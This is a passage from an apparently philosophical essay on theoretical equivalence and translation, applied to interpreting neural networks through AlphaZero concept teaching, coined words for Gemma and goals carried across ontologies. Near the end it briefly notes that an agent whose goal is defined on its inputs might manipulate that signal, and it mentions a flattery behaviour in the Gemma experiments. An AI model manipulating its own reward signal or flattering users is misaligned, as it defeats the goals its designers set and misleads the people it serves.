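Meadows therefore treats the objects of a structure as atoms, which have no members. He then builds a universe of sets of atoms, sets of those sets, and so on without end. Anything that a formula about this universe picks out counts as definable in the structure. Definitional equivalence and bi-interpretability carry over with almost no change, as do many textbook proofs. General relativity and the theory of Einstein algebras are bi-interpretable in this sense. The framework also needs no choice of arrows, which Meadows considers an advantage because two people can translate each other's languages without mentioning arrows.

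Meadows uses symmetries to show that theories are inequivalent. If two theories are bi-interpretable, each model must have the same group of symmetries as its counterpart. A single featureless object has only the trivial symmetry, while two such objects can also be swapped, so the theories of one thing and of two things are not bi-interpretable. This test cannot distinguish structures that have only the trivial symmetry. Meadows finds other ways to compare some theories with many such models, but the framework is limited in how it can compare particular structures of this kind. Irregular models are therefore a problem for Meadows's approach as well as for the approach that uses categories.

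### General relativity and teleparallel gravity

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. In teleparallel gravity, spacetime is always flat and gravity comes from torsion, a twisting of directions as one carries them along a path. The two theories make the same predictions, at least locally, and physicists often call the second "the teleparallel equivalent of general relativity".

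Weatherall and Meskhidze argue that general relativity and teleparallel gravity are not equivalent. Both have a metric, which determines distances and times, and a rule for carrying a direction from place to place without turning it. General relativity requires a rule without torsion, and exactly one such rule fits any given metric. Teleparallel gravity requires a rule without curvature, and many such rules fit the same metric. One can construct such a rule by choosing four mutually perpendicular directions at every point, one in time and three in space, and stipulating that these count as constant. Rotating the chosen directions by different amounts at different points gives a different rule for the same metric. Many teleparallel models therefore correspond to one model of general relativity, and they are not all isomorphic. So the theories fail categorical equivalence and every stricter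 criterion, and teleparallel gravity has surplus structure.

One could try the remedy that worked for potentials and add arrows between all the teleparallel models with the same metric. Weatherall and Meskhidze reject this because those models share only the metric, so the resulting theory is just general relativity. A similar complaint applies to potentials, since gauge transformations preserve only the field. But physicists can give up the differences between potentials without losing anything they want from the theory, whereas the added arrows would remove the flat spacetime that is the main attraction of teleparallel gravity.

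### From strictest to loosest

Each criterion in this table is looser than the one above it.

| Criterion | What must match | A pair that meets it but fails the stricter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | all consequences, in one vocabulary | none, since this is the strictest |
| Definitional equivalence | all consequences, once each theory has defined the other's terms | orders with "less than" and with "less than or equal to" |
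| Morita equivalence | the same, with definitions of new kinds of object | the geometries of points and of lines |
| Categorical equivalence | the pattern of arrows among models | the free and linked theories of one object |
| Empirical equivalence | all predictions | general relativity and teleparallel gravity, at least locally |

Empirical equivalence comes last only because philosophers who apply the other criteria to physics also require it. Two theories can match formally and still make different predictions.

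The newer proposals do not all have a fixed place in this order. Hudetz proves that definable categorical equivalence lies between Morita and categorical equivalence when the arrows are exactly the maps that preserve everything the theory's vocabulary can express. This can fail with other arrows, as it does for the geometries with coordinates. Bi-interpretability in Meadows's sense implies that the categories are equivalent if their arrows are isomorphisms. According to Weatherall and Meskhidze, March's criterion does not fit neatly into the order but is certainly no looser than categorical equivalence.

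A pair of theories that fails one criterion in the table also fails every stricter one, so Weatherall and Meskhidze had to test only categorical equivalence. An engineer can likewise start with the least strict criterion, matching predictions, and stop at the first failure.

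## Whether a formal match is enough for sameness of content

A grain of pollen in water jitters because water molecules keep hitting it. In the theory of this Brownian motion, the grain's displacement over a time t is random, with an average of zero and a variance of σ²t, where σ measures how strongly the grain jitters. A grain that typically drifts 2 micrometres in one minute therefore drifts about 4 micrometres in four. In its simplest form, the same mathematics describes share prices. If a price typically changes by 2 cents in one minute, it changes by about 4 cents in four. As Weatherall points out, replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns the pollen theory into the share theory, and the reverse replacement turns it back. The two theories therefore translate perfectly into each other, even though one is about pollen and the other is about share prices.

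Lawrence Sklar raised this objection to Glymour's proposal in 1982, using two one-sentence theories, "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes". Swapping one noun for the other translates each theory into the other, so they are definitionally equivalent. But they make different claims, and the one about lions is false. Sklar concluded that a criterion that ignores what the words mean cannot be sufficient.

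Defenders of the formal criteria reply that they also require empirical equivalence. The theories of pollen and of prices predict different things, so they don't meet this requirement. Weatherall and Meskhidze deny that categorical equivalence is purely formal, because it includes this empirical requirement and because someone has to choose the categories.

Teitel (2021), in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, argues that requiring empirical equivalence does not solve the problem. Suppose space is absolute, as Newton thought. One person claims that the universe's centre of mass moves through it at 1 metre per second, and another says 2. The two claims have the same logical form and no observation could decide between them, but they contradict each other. The problem remains when the rest of Newton's physics is included, because adding the velocity of the centre of mass to every velocity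 turns the first theory into the second and leaves Newton's laws and all relative motions unchanged.

A defender could answer that absolute speed is surplus structure, so the two people do not really disagree. Many physicists would accept this, but it is a view about what the world contains, which the formal match does not establish.

Another reply is that nobody holds a theory that consists of one sentence. People also believe, for example, that nothing is both a lion and a tiger. If we add that sentence to both theories, they have the same vocabulary but different consequences, so they are not definitionally equivalent. However, they become equivalent again if we rename the shared symbols before comparing them, as logicians usually do. Teitel answers that no published proof of equivalence covers everything a community believes, and that probably nobody could write such a theory down.

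### Equivalence as sameness of interpretation

Kevin Coffey argued in 2014 that two formulations express the same theory if they have the same physical interpretation, meaning that they describe the same objects, arranged in the same way and governed by the same laws. This view would explain why philosophers who accept the same theorems still disagree about whether gravity as a force and gravity as curvature are one theory. It would also explain why potentials match fields only after someone adds gauge transformations, because the reason for adding them is a judgement about which parts of the potentials are physically real.

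Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific representation and theoretical equivalence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way scientists use models. A scientist reasons from a model to conclusions about a target, as a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*). For Nguyen, two theories are equivalent if their models license the same claims about the same targets. Newton's and Lagrange's models of the spring license the same claims about where the weight will be. Whether Lagrange's model also licenses the claim that the spring pulls on the weight depends on how physicists use the model, and can't be determined by calculating with the Lagrangian.

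Weatherall agrees that equivalent theories must make the same claims about the world. He thinks the remaining dispute is over how hard it is to find out what those claims are. *Theoretical Equivalence Made Easy* treats this as easy for effective quantum field theories, which describe matter only at a given level of energy. It takes the ontology of such a theory to be whatever the theory posits, and it counts two of these theories as equivalent if they describe exactly the same physical propositions, a test that even isomorphic theories can fail.

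If interpretation is hard, formal criteria can help show the options, as the choice of arrows did for Newtonian gravitation. Weatherall also points out that people can express interpretations in different ways, just as they can express theories, so someone has to decide whether two interpretations are the same. This is a serious difficulty for Coffey's view, because an interpretation is itself a body of claims.

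### Teitel's argument and North's middle way

Teitel goes further than Sklar and Coffey and concludes that formal criteria have little significance outside mathematics. He starts from what Putnam called trivial semantic conventionality, the platitude that people can use any sentence or mathematical object to represent almost anything. For example, a community could use English as we do, except that writing a sentence in a certain font negates it. A mathematical object therefore has no content until someone uses it to represent something.

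Teitel's main example is the proof that general relativity and the theory of Einstein algebras are categorically equivalent. Rosenstock, Barrett and Weatherall inferred that the two formalisms have "the same capacities to represent physical situations", and suggested that this undercuts the old dispute over whether spacetime points exist. But if people can use anything to represent anything, all formalisms have the same capacities. Teitel thinks the most plausible alternative reading is that physicists could use the two formalisms interchangeably. The inference then also needs the premise that formalisms with the same content for the purposes of physics have the same content altogether.

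Teitel rejects that premise with a case from the philosophy of mind. Two theories share the standard formalism of particle physics, but one adds the claim that all fundamental particles are conscious, and the other adds the claim that none are. Replacing "conscious" with "not conscious" translates each theory into the other, and physicists can do their work with either, but the two theories plainly contradict each other.

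Teitel points out that Newton and Leibniz argued about points of space and time long before physicists had their current mathematics of spacetime. This is a reply to a defender who might say that we understand consciousness independently of physics but know what a spacetime point is only from that mathematics. Textbooks also have to explain their formalism in ordinary language, with phrases such as "representing mass density", which works only if readers already partly understand the words.

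One could still look for an extra condition that, together with a formal match and empirical equivalence, guarantees sameness of content. Teitel thinks any such condition will either come so close to sameness of content that the formal match is redundant, or require so little beyond empirical equivalence that it does not justify concluding that the content is the same.

North (2022), in *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence*, accepts that we can make any formalism represent anything by stipulation, but holds that some choices are better than others. For example, we could combine the position and velocity of the weight on the spring into a single number by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. No information would be lost, but the number would jump as the position passed from 0.19 to 0.20, although the weight moves smoothly. Scientists have good reasons to avoid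 such a formalism. North concludes that we can learn about the physical world from a theory's best formulation, and that the right kind of formal equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for full equivalence. She is willing to separate theories that physicists often treat as one, and Barrett (2022), in *Coordinates, Structure, and Classical Mechanics*, reviews her argument that Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics are inequivalent.

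North's position seems the most defensible of these. Teitel's examples show that a formal match can hold between theories with different content, but they do not show that a mismatch between well-chosen formulations is uninformative. Glymour used definitional equivalence only to show that theories differ. Teitel objects that most recent work proves positive results, which is a fair complaint about what philosophers infer from them. If an engineer compares a theory extracted from a network with the physicist's, a failed match is therefore stronger evidence that their content differs than a successful match is that it is the same, provided the extraction was good.

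### When physicists call two theories dual

Physicists have found pairs of theories, called duals, that match formally but seem to describe very different worlds. One of the simplest examples comes from string theory, in which the basic objects are tiny strings. Suppose that one dimension of space is a circle of radius R. A closed string can travel around the circle, and it can also wrap around it like a rubber band around a tube. In suitable units, these contribute

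(n/R)² + (wR)²

to the square of the string's mass. The whole number n measures its momentum around the circle, and w is the number of times it wraps around. If we replace R with 1/R and swap n and w, the sum stays the same. With R = 2, n = 3 and w = 1, it is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. With R = ½, n = 1 and w = 3, it is 4 + 2.25, which is again 6.25. Every state of a string on the large circle has a partner with the same mass on the small one, and the match extends to the theories' other quantities. Physicists call this T-duality.

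*Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro 2019) analyses duality as an isomorphism between two formulations of a theory. According to Weatherall, De Haro considers the formulations before they have a full physical interpretation, because a duality may not preserve that interpretation. De Haro and Jeremy Butterfield developed this approach in a 2025 book. *Dualities in Physics* (De Haro and Cinti 2026) draws on that book to defend a mixed view of equivalence, in which a duality meets the formal requirement but the interpretations must also agree.

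A pair of dual theories can be interpreted internally or externally. On an internal interpretation, the content of each theory is only what the two share. For T-duality, this includes the masses but not the radius of the circle, so the two theories can be equivalent. On an external interpretation, the content also includes facts specific to one side. If R is the circle's actual radius, a theory in which R is 2 contradicts one in which R is ½. Dean Rickles favours something like the internal interpretation, and suggests that apparent conflicts between duals are as insignificant as differences between potentials that give the same field. Butterfield has argued that duals can make incompatible claims about the world.

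A similar dispute concerns models related by a symmetry, such as two models of a star cluster that differ only in a uniform motion. *The Epistemology of Equivalence* (Ehrenfels, 2025) uses "interpretationalists" for those who think we may always treat such models as equivalent if observation cannot distinguish them, and "motivationalists" for those who first require a coherent account of the reality the models share. For T-duality, this account would have to describe a world in which the circle has no definite radius. The motivationalists' demand is reasonable, because without such an account we know what to leave out of both theories but not what the world is like if they are true.

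### Newman's objection

An interpretation that keeps only shared structure may have very little content. Bertrand Russell had held that we know only the structure of the unobserved physical world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing beyond the number of things in the world.

Take a family in which Ann is the parent of Ben and Cara, Ben is the parent of Dan, and Cara is the parent of Eve. Now put five coins on a table and assign one to each person. Say that one coin "begets" another if the first coin's person is a parent of the second coin's person. The coins now have exactly the structure of the family. The same method works in general. If a relation R holds among the members of one collection, and f pairs them one to one with the members of another, we can define a relation S on the second collection:

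S(f(x), f(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds.

The coins and the family have the same structure by construction. A larger collection of coins also works, since we can ignore the extras. So it is true that some relation among the coins has the family's structure, but we learn from this only that there are at least five coins. Russell conceded the point. The objection applies to any comparison that allows every mapping, including unrestricted maps from networks to algorithms.

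Philosophers have answered by restricting which relations or mappings count. One option is to keep the meanings of observational words fixed, as a Ramsey sentence does when it replaces each theoretical term, such as "gravitational field", with "there is something that". This ties the theory to observation, but Newman's construction still works on the unobserved part if there are enough unobserved things.

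A stronger restriction allows only relations that mark real divisions in nature. It would allow being a parent but exclude "begetting" among coins. The restriction answers the objection but assumes that nature has such divisions and that we can recognise them.

Hudetz requires that one set of definitions work for every model. This excludes the coins, because a list of which person goes with which coin is useless for another family, but it does not connect either theory to the world. Hudetz adds that mappings must preserve interpretation, which helps only if we already know what the theories are about. James Nguyen's thesis, *How models represent*, similarly concludes that a structural match bears at most on how accurate a scientific model is as a representation, and that something else must make it a representation first. An inaccurate street plan of Paris is still a map of Paris, even if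 another city's streets happen to fit it better.

### Judging theories by how they can be extended

Arana Segura (2025), in *Equivalence and Theory Expansion*, proposes combining form and content by asking how people could extend each theory. Scientists usually embed a theory in a wider body of claims, and the way they already use its terms limits how they can embed it. Two theories may match as they stand but differ in their possible extensions.

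Suppose two people write Maxwell's equations with different letters, ρ and μ, for electric charge density. Dewar (2023), in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, questions the common view that interpreting equations means importing meaning from some other discourse. According to Arana Segura, Dewar's answer to the case of the two letters is that the rules of a joint language allow us to derive "ρ = μ". Arana Segura objects that we could equally write rules for a joint language in which everything is a lion exactly when it is a tiger. The rules need a justification, which he finds in how people used the terms beforehand. People used both letters for charge density, so any joint language that continues both uses makes "ρ = μ" trivially true. In a joint language that continues the uses of "lion" and "tiger", the sentence "everything is a lion if and only if it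 is a tiger" is a substantial and false claim, so it cannot serve as a definition, and the proof of definitional equivalence fails.

The same approach separates some theories that seem to have the same content. If all truths of mathematics are necessary, arithmetic and set theory are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. But if we add to each theory a word for some ordinary kind of thing and a way to count, their expressive power differs. Arithmetic can express the claim that there are finitely many things of that kind. Set theory can also express the claim that there are exactly as many of them as there are real numbers.

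The theories of pollen motion and share prices also differ in how they can be extended. Einstein showed in 1905 that pollen jitters more in warmer water and less in more viscous water. A physicist can therefore add temperature and viscosity to the pollen theory, but nothing in the way traders use "price" allows the same addition to the theory of share prices.

Extensions can also reveal causes. *Expanding the domain of discourse reveals structure already there but hidden*, a forum post, gives the example of rain and wet pavements. Records of the two may fit more than one causal explanation, but if someone throws water on the pavement and no rain follows, we can rule out that wet pavements cause rain.

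Arana Segura offers no general rule for deciding which extensions count, and doubts that there is one, because the answer depends on how people use each theory. His proposal explains why Sklar's counterexample works, but it replaces the question of content with a question about use. This replacement is useful when a theory has users, but it is harder to apply to a network, whose internal states get their roles from training rather than from anyone deciding what they should stand for.

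### What a network's internal state could stand for

An electrical circuit made of a coil and a capacitor follows the same equation as the weight on a spring, with charge in place of position and current in place of velocity. Suppose the engineer's network has a unit whose activation is proportional to the weight's velocity. If someone trained an identical network on the same numbers, but those numbers recorded charge instead of position, the corresponding unit's activation would be proportional to the current. The two networks would match in every formal respect, but four things might still make the first unit stand for velocity rather than current.

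The causes of a unit's activity might settle what it represents. The first network's data came from a sensor on the weight, so the unit responds to the weight and not to a circuit, which is the right subject. But the unit also responds to the voltage in the sensor's wire, which is a closer cause than the weight. And if every recording came from the same weight, momentum is proportional to velocity, so the unit tracks both equally well.

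A state's effects on output show what role it plays without showing what it is about. If the engineer raises the unit's activation and the next predicted position shifts as it would for a faster weight, the network uses the unit as a velocity. But the output is only a number, and the same change would shift the second network's output, which predicts charge, by the same amount.

**Its use in a task.** Suppose the network controls a brake that has to stop the weight. If the sensor becomes faulty, the unit will still match the voltage in the wire, but the brake will fail. That is a reason to say that the unit represents the weight inaccurately rather than the voltage accurately. Similarly, according to *Denotation Inference and Scientific Representation*, inferentialists such as Mauricio Suárez hold that a scientific model represents because of how people use it to draw conclusions about a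 target. Use is less helpful for deciding what the unit represents if the network only has to predict the next number in a list, since charge and position would then serve equally well.

The engineer could label the unit "velocity". This label would be a hypothesis about what the unit represents, whereas a label in a textbook settles what a letter stands for, as Teitel emphasises. Changing the unit's label to "current" would not alter the sensor, the prediction or the brake. But the label does settle what the symbol means in the theory the engineer extracts, so if the label is wrong, the physicist's theory is being compared with a false description of the network.

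Combining causes and use works best here because it gives the engineer a reason to require that any translation map the network's inputs and outputs to positions of the weight. This requirement excludes the circuit but leaves open the choice between velocity and momentum, which no recording of a single weight can settle. The engineer would have to train a network on several weights, with mass as an additional input, and then double the mass while keeping the motion the same. A unit that stands for velocity should keep its value, while one that stands for momentum should double its value.

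## Whether a successful theory could resist translation

An engineer who labels a unit "velocity" assumes that one of the physicist's terms fits it, but perhaps none does. A network might predict the weight's motion perfectly, and even work a brake that stops it, using a theory that nobody can put into human terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a network's effectively untranslatable concepts "alien concepts". It conjectures that few or none of them matter to what networks do, and notes that interpretability research seems to depend on some version of this conjecture. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far concentrated on concepts that people readily understand.

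### Davidson's argument

Some philosophers have held that people in different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, systems of categories so unlike that one cannot be translated into another. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this makes no sense. His argument against wholly different schemes has six premises:

1. Two people have different schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other.
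2. To recognise a wholly different scheme, we would therefore need a test for being a language that does not depend on translation.
3. The usual tests are that a language organises the world (or our experience of it), or that it fits the evidence.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise, just as organising a closet means arranging what is in it. If we can pick out those things, the language that organises them is already much like ours.
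5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true.
6. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation.

The test for a wholly different scheme would then be whether it is "largely true but not translatable", and by the last premise we do not understand that test. This premise relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. For example, he required a theory of truth for German to imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

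Davidson considered a short argument: any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He believed this, but thought that merely asserting it would make translatability part of the definition of a language. Definitions in machine learning can also build in translatability. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a network as having a world model only if a simple function of its activations matches a person's description of the world, which rules out an untranslatable world model by definition.

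The fifth premise is open to dispute. Bohmian and standard quantum mechanics seem to fit the same evidence but contradict each other, so a realist will say that a theory can fit the evidence without being true. An engineer can check that a network fits the evidence without deciding whether its theory is true. But even this check requires some translation, because the engineer has to read the network's outputs as positions of the weight. We also can't tell that a system acts well without some idea of what it is doing. Davidson therefore seems right that translation cannot fail completely for a system whose success we can recognise. However, we might be able to translate only the system's inputs and outputs, and nothing in between.

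Davidson treats partial failure separately. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts must work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. If a friend sees a ketch and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," the friend may have mistaken the boat or may use "yawl" differently. Interpreters must start by assuming that speakers are right about most things, an assumption Davidson calls charity. Even then, no principle determines whether a remaining disagreement is about beliefs or concepts. An engineer would face the same choice over a unit that matches the weight's velocity in small swings but is 2 per cent too high in large ones. The unit might be a slightly inaccurate measure of velocity or an exact measure of something that physics has no name for.

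Engineers have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a pattern of activation, record when it occurs, change it and measure the effect on the output before anyone can say what it stands for. If a scheme is any set of internal distinctions that guides predictions, something can be a scheme even if we cannot translate it. Davidson could reply that having causes and effects does not make a state a concept, since a thermostat's states have them too. That would protect his conclusion about languages and beliefs, but an untranslatable state could still affect what a network does. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) objects that philosophers have either imagined aliens with minds like ours or concluded, as Davidson does, that aliens unlike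 us have no language. It argues that neural networks are already more alien than the aliens philosophers imagined.

### Kuhn and Quine

Thomas Kuhn called successive scientific theories incommensurable if they have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he introduced the idea in 1962 as a broad difference in problems, methods and concepts. He later narrowed it to a local failure of translation, affecting small groups of terms defined through one another. This failure arises when two theories sort the same things into incompatible kinds. Kuhn repeatedly said that such theories can still be compared.

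Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. We can still translate Ptolemy's "planet" as a body that wanders against the background of the stars. Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" is harder to translate. In the 1770s he produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and he chose the name because the gas seemed to be air without phlogiston, ready to absorb it. Antoine Lavoisier called the gas oxygen and held that burning things take it in. No modern phrase both makes Priestley's reports of experiments true and keeps their connection with phlogiston. "Oxygen" makes the reports true but loses the connection, while "air that has lost its phlogiston" keeps the connection but leaves the reports about nothing, because phlogiston does not exist.

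Davidson remarks that Kuhn is brilliant at describing old theories in modern language, which suggests that they are translatable. But people can learn a theory without translating it term by term. As a student, Kuhn found passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he realised that the word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. He had to learn the old concept before he could explain it in English.

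W. V. Quine, by contrast, worried that too many translations would fit. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2026) applies this argument to black-box algorithms and expects only partial interpretations of them.

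The spring is an exact example. Suppose the theory extracted from the network has two quantities, u and v. The rate of change of u is v, and the rate of change of v is −u. In units where the mass and stiffness are both 1, the engineer can translate u as position and v as momentum, or u as momentum and v as minus the position. Both translations turn the two laws into true laws of the spring, but they give different positions for the weight. Here the engineer can use the sensor to choose between them, because the network's inputs are positions.

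### Four kinds of failure

People may call a network's theory untranslatable for four different reasons, and the formal criteria treat them differently.

| Failure | Example | What the formal criteria imply |
|---|---|---|
| No translation exists | set theory has no interpretation in Peano arithmetic, if set theory is consistent | the theories are not even mutually interpretable |
| A translation exists only after we add concepts | a theory of positions and times needs the concept of mass to express Newton's claims | definitional and Morita equivalence fail until someone adds the concept |
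| A translation exists but is too long to follow | a definition that is an enormous lookup table | the theories can still be equivalent, because no criterion limits length |
| Several translations exist and disagree | the two translations of u and v | the theories can still be equivalent, because one translation that works is enough |

Translation can also work in only one direction. Arithmetic can be interpreted in set theory, but not the reverse. Davidson set such asymmetries aside, but they matter for networks. Equivalence requires translation both ways, whereas an engineer who only wants to understand the network needs only to translate its theory into physics. For instance, a theory that contains only the ratio k/m can be translated into Newton's theory, although Newton's separate masses and stiffnesses cannot be translated back.

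A failed search does not prove that no translation exists. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may overlook a counterpart in an unfamiliar form. It defines a partial translation as a pair of maps, inspired by bi-interpretability. It also says that no one can compare two sets of concepts from a neutral position.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that networks could represent distinctions that people cannot describe. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealised, continuous space of internal states has vastly more possible properties, so most of them have no description. The authors accept that it is an empirical question whether trained networks use distinctions beyond human concepts. In one sense, any property that a network computes does have a finite description, because an engineer could use the network's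 wiring and weights to write each unit's activation as a formula in the inputs. But the formula would specify only when the unit is active, not what it stands for.

The length of such formulas is a more realistic worry. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A property can hold for any subset of these combinations, so there are about 10^315,653 possible properties. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, one can write fewer than 10^1,478 formulas of up to 1,000 symbols. Almost every property of the twenty inputs therefore needs a definition longer than 1,000 symbols. A trained network's concepts may have shorter definitions, since training may favour regular properties. Even so, a proof of definitional equivalence does not guarantee that a person could follow the translation.

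New words can help with two of these failures. If a definition is too long, a new word can abbreviate it without adding content. If a theory cannot define the concept at all, a new word does add content, and conceptual distance is the number of such additions. Disagreeing translations need a different remedy. Whenever a theory can be translated into itself with some of its terms standing for different things, as the theory of u and v can, each translation of it has another that disagrees with it. Machine-learning researchers have found conditions under which the data rule out most of these alternatives.

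### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept they lack. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could still be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have.

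They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the worse line. The concept thus had to be at least as strongly present in the play that AlphaZero chose. To find promising positions, they used those in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

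Most of the candidates failed one of two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves could learn them from examples and apply them to new positions. Selecting for teachability eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A concept also had to be new, which the researchers judged by whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed v better than patterns from human games did. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

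Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the concepts in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

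| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

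Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the lessons may have just prompted the players to look for strange moves. No grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the researchers included that comparison when they taught the earlier versions of the network. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could score well with a different concept that recommended the same moves, as Quine would expect.

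The study is still good evidence that experts can learn from a network something that nobody has put into words. But chess is a favourable case, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the board, the rules and the aim of the game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the early layers of another chess network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the drop in accuracy could also mean that those layers discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

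### Coining words for a network's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people and networks do not share. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". Using a new word also helps researchers remember that the network's concept may differ from the nearest human one.

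Such differences are easy to miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a network's activations with the letters of the alphabet. Only 5 per cent of 936 comparisons gave a close match. In 55 per cent, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's text fragments but was typically 2.7 times too broad. The feature for "b", for example, also covered "getBean" and "listBox". The network's concept was roughly "this letter near the start", which is easy to express once someone has noticed it.

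Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, coined words for Gemma, a small Google language model, by adding them to its vocabulary and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They adjusted the numbers that represent each word until requests using it produced the behaviour in a set of examples, such as flattery or one-sentence replies. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples.

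The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant and tested its answers by substituting them for the words. Descriptions compiled from a questionnaire closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, but the first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25 per cent. Substitution is a useful test because it checks whether a translation has the same effect as the original.

The seven concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance, so these results do not show that the method can find unfamiliar concepts. Another experiment came closer, in which the researchers taught Gemma a new word for answers that a stronger network, Gemini, rated as more probable than a reference answer. This property has no obvious human description. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it had only a few examples to follow.

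*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a fictional tower in Montevideo. The network learned from its new word that the tower was a landmark there, but often made up its height and the dates in its history. A word learned this way may convey the general idea of a concept without the claims that a theory makes about it.

Familiar words can be misleading too. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its new word for one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut a version of Gemini's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. Davidson had warned that keeping an old vocabulary is no evidence that the concepts have stayed the same. Here, two networks responded to an ordinary English word in a way that few English speakers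 would expect.

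## When one system's hidden variables determine another's

Researchers can compare a network with a theory by describing the network's world model as a probability distribution, without having to extract sentences from it. The distribution gives the chance of each combination of observations and latent variables. Researchers can then ask whether the latent variables of one system determine those of another. A designer needs to know this if a system must keep a goal stated in human terms after it develops different terms of its own.

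### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

Suppose a programmer builds an agent that knows classical physics and gives it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. If it later adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal into its new ontology.

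The programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever ontology it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmer cares about the environment, and an input signal is only a proxy for it. The agent might also manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, and the model moves to its next state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The next state then produces a sensation. The old and new ontologies have different states but the same actions and sensations. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a state in the new ontology is then the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities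 φ gives them.

To choose φ, he pairs it with a second map ψ that runs from old states to new ones. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new ontologies, and let A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each sensation in each state. Good maps make

ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and A₀φ ≈ A₁.

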